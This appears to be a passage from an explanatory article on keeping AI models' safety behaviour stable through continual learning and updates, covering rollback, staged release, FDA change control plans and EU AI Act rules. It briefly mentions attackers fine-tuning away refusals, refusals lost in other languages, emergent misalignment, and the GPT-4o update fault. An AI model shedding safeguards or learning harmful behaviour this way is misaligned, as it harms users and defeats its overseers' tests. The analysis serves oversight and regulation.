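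The engineer can remove this conflict by excluding questions about the drug from the distillation and keeping it for everything else. Protection is useful during a fix because ten examples about one drug could otherwise make the model refuse harmless medical questions. *Safety at One Shot* shows that a one-example update can restore refusals, but its models had no added protection against change, so the experiment doesn't show how a strongly protected model would respond. Excluding the right questions is difficult if the engineer doesn't know how far the fault extends, since the same dosing mistake may affect several related drugs.

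OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by changing the system prompt, which avoided the difficulty because it left the weights unchanged. This kind of fix works only where the provider controls the prompt.

Resistance to change can also hinder an attacker who tries to fine-tune away a model's refusals. The methods described so far protect against this only when the provider runs the training and applies them. Someone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model without the penalty or the replay buffer.

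### Behaviour outside the protected cases

If an updated model gives the same answers as before to a set of stored requests, that is only weak evidence about how it will answer different ones. For example, a language model may keep its refusals in English but lose them in another language. Storing a wider range of requests reduces this problem, and testing on requests not used in the update shows how much of it remains.

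Some methods offer stronger assurance because they limit what an update can change. Suppose a phone's photo album sorts pictures using a frozen network with fixed prototypes, and its owner adds the class "pot". Old photos can then only keep their labels or change to "pot", so a tester only has to look for photos that changed to "pot". A good average score doesn't narrow the search in this way.

Stable behaviour also doesn't show what new abilities a model has gained. The *Mint* article imagines a law firm whose model learns from every opinion and correction its lawyers write, and becomes exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could use. A hospital's model could similarly learn of treatments that kill without leaving evidence. Both models might still pass every old test. In a related case, called emergent misalignment, a model learns bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples.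 The only way to address this problem is to test for new abilities as well as lost ones, and to limit what the model may learn from.

The article concludes that developers should build safeguards that survive continual learning, and that deployers should then be strictly liable for any harm that results from what they teach the model. It compares this to electricity, where the supplier's responsibility ends at the meter. Under such a rule, keeping safety training stable would become one of the developer's main duties. But a deployer would need good evidence that the safeguards last, and the experiments on language models show that whether they do depends on the data, the order of the updates and the model.

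### Retesting, staged release and rollback

A provider could ignore stability during training and rely on checks afterwards. It would rerun all its safety tests on the updated model and reject the update if any result was too poor. If the update passed, the provider would release it to a small share of users, look for problems, and increase the share in steps. If something went wrong, it would restore the old version.

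Releasing an update in stages limits how many people are exposed to a fault. If a full release would cause 1,000 failures a day, a release to 1% of users would cause about ten. Those ten can reveal the fault only if someone recognises them as failures. OpenAI had tested its update on a small number of users, and the results counted in favour of releasing it.

Unlike other remedies, rollback works even when nobody understands what went wrong. It also takes little storage. A copy of ResNet18's 11 million parameters takes about 44 megabytes, so even a phone can keep the previous version. However, rollback can't undo harm that has already happened, and it discards whatever the model learned from the update. If a problem from the third update appears only after the fifth, rolling back also discards the fourth and fifth. With a frozen network, the owner can avoid this by deleting the prototype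 for one class and keeping the others.

For a company that releases a few versions a year, retesting and rollback are probably more important than any method against forgetting. Retesting can find losses from any cause, including the side effects of intended changes, and rollback can undo them. Both help much less when a model updates separately on a million phones, because nobody can examine each version and most owners will never report a mistake. In that case the update method has to provide most of the protection, although each phone could automatically run a short test and reject an update that fails.

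### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement makes frequent retraining slow. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the agency's December 2024 guidance, noted that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time.

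FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version from August 2025, describes a way to approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
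2. A protocol for developing, validating and implementing them.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce those risks.

The protocol matters most for stability. Under the December 2024 text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), the protocol must include tests with acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets beforehand. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. According to a legal summary on Mondaq of the 2025 version, a change needs a new submission if it is not in the plan or can't meet the plan's criteria. Changes must also stay within the device's intended use.

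Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain a chest X-ray classifier on images from new machines, provided that it still detects at least 92% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears at least 88% of healthy patients. A retrained version that reaches 94% and 90% meets both criteria, even if it misclassifies some patients whom the old version classified correctly. The guidance therefore calls for retesting, but for stability only as far as the criteria require it. A manufacturer could add a limit on such errors (negative flips), but the definition of the protocol doesn't mention one.

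The December text also covers continuous learning, where software changes the model automatically. The software would presumably also have to apply the acceptance criteria, because no person reviews each change before it takes effect.

The guidance consists of recommendations, but the exemption from new submissions is set out in law, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, the FDA may also require labelling that helps people use the device safely as it changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as the plan intended. These requirements could address the problem that Bansal and colleagues studied, provided that doctors learn where the new version makes mistakes, not just that the device has been updated.

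Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes made under the plan. The basis for comparison therefore stays the same even if the existing device has since changed many times.

### What the EU AI Act asks

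The European Union's AI Act applies its main rules on updates to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements for risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among others. For hiring systems and most other uses the Act lists as high-risk, *Article 43* lets the provider do the assessment itself, without an outside body.

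Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current user will keep using the system. A company that makes such a modification to another provider's system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on these duties.

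Under Article 43(4), changes to a continually learning system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that time. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plan but applies specifically to learning systems.

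Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring system might reject most applicants from one region and then learn from the records of the people the company hired. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime.

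The Act therefore requires stability only in levels of performance, not in individual answers. It requires retesting when an unplanned change is substantial. A classifier could still meet the accuracy requirement after an update that changes hundreds of answers from right to wrong and hundreds from wrong to right. A small update that gives the system a new intended purpose requires a new assessment, even if every old answer stays the same. If the provider of a medical classifier expects hospitals to add diagnoses from a few examples, it would do well to describe these additions, and the tests they must pass, in the initial assessment.

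Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. CERRE gives the example of a company that periodically retrains its hiring system on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the system's performance across demographic groups. Another company might lower the cut-off for its shortlist without changing the model at all. The classification also has a gap. If a plan had covered the update to the hospital's risk system in advance, the update would probably not be a substantial modification, even though it made the alarm system less reliable.

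It's also unclear how the rules treat an unplanned safety fix. CERRE describes the definition of substantial modification as neutral about direction, since it also covers changes that take a system out of the high-risk category. Read literally, the definition could require a new assessment for a fix that improves compliance, which might discourage providers from making it. The EU's older guidance on product rules is more lenient, because it treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

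General-purpose chat systems fit these rules poorly because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare an update with. A change like the GPT-4o update would have had no assessed baseline under the high-risk rules. It is also uncertain how far a developer can test an update on some of its users before the full duties apply. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but CERRE found no equivalent for general-purpose models.

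Most of the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, including those in Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety laws. Article 43 is in a part of the Act not listed under the new dates, but its assessments check compliance with the postponed requirements. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online text did not yet include the changes.

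Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply becomes subject to them only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives some providers a reason to avoid major changes to old systems, whether or not those systems are safe. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
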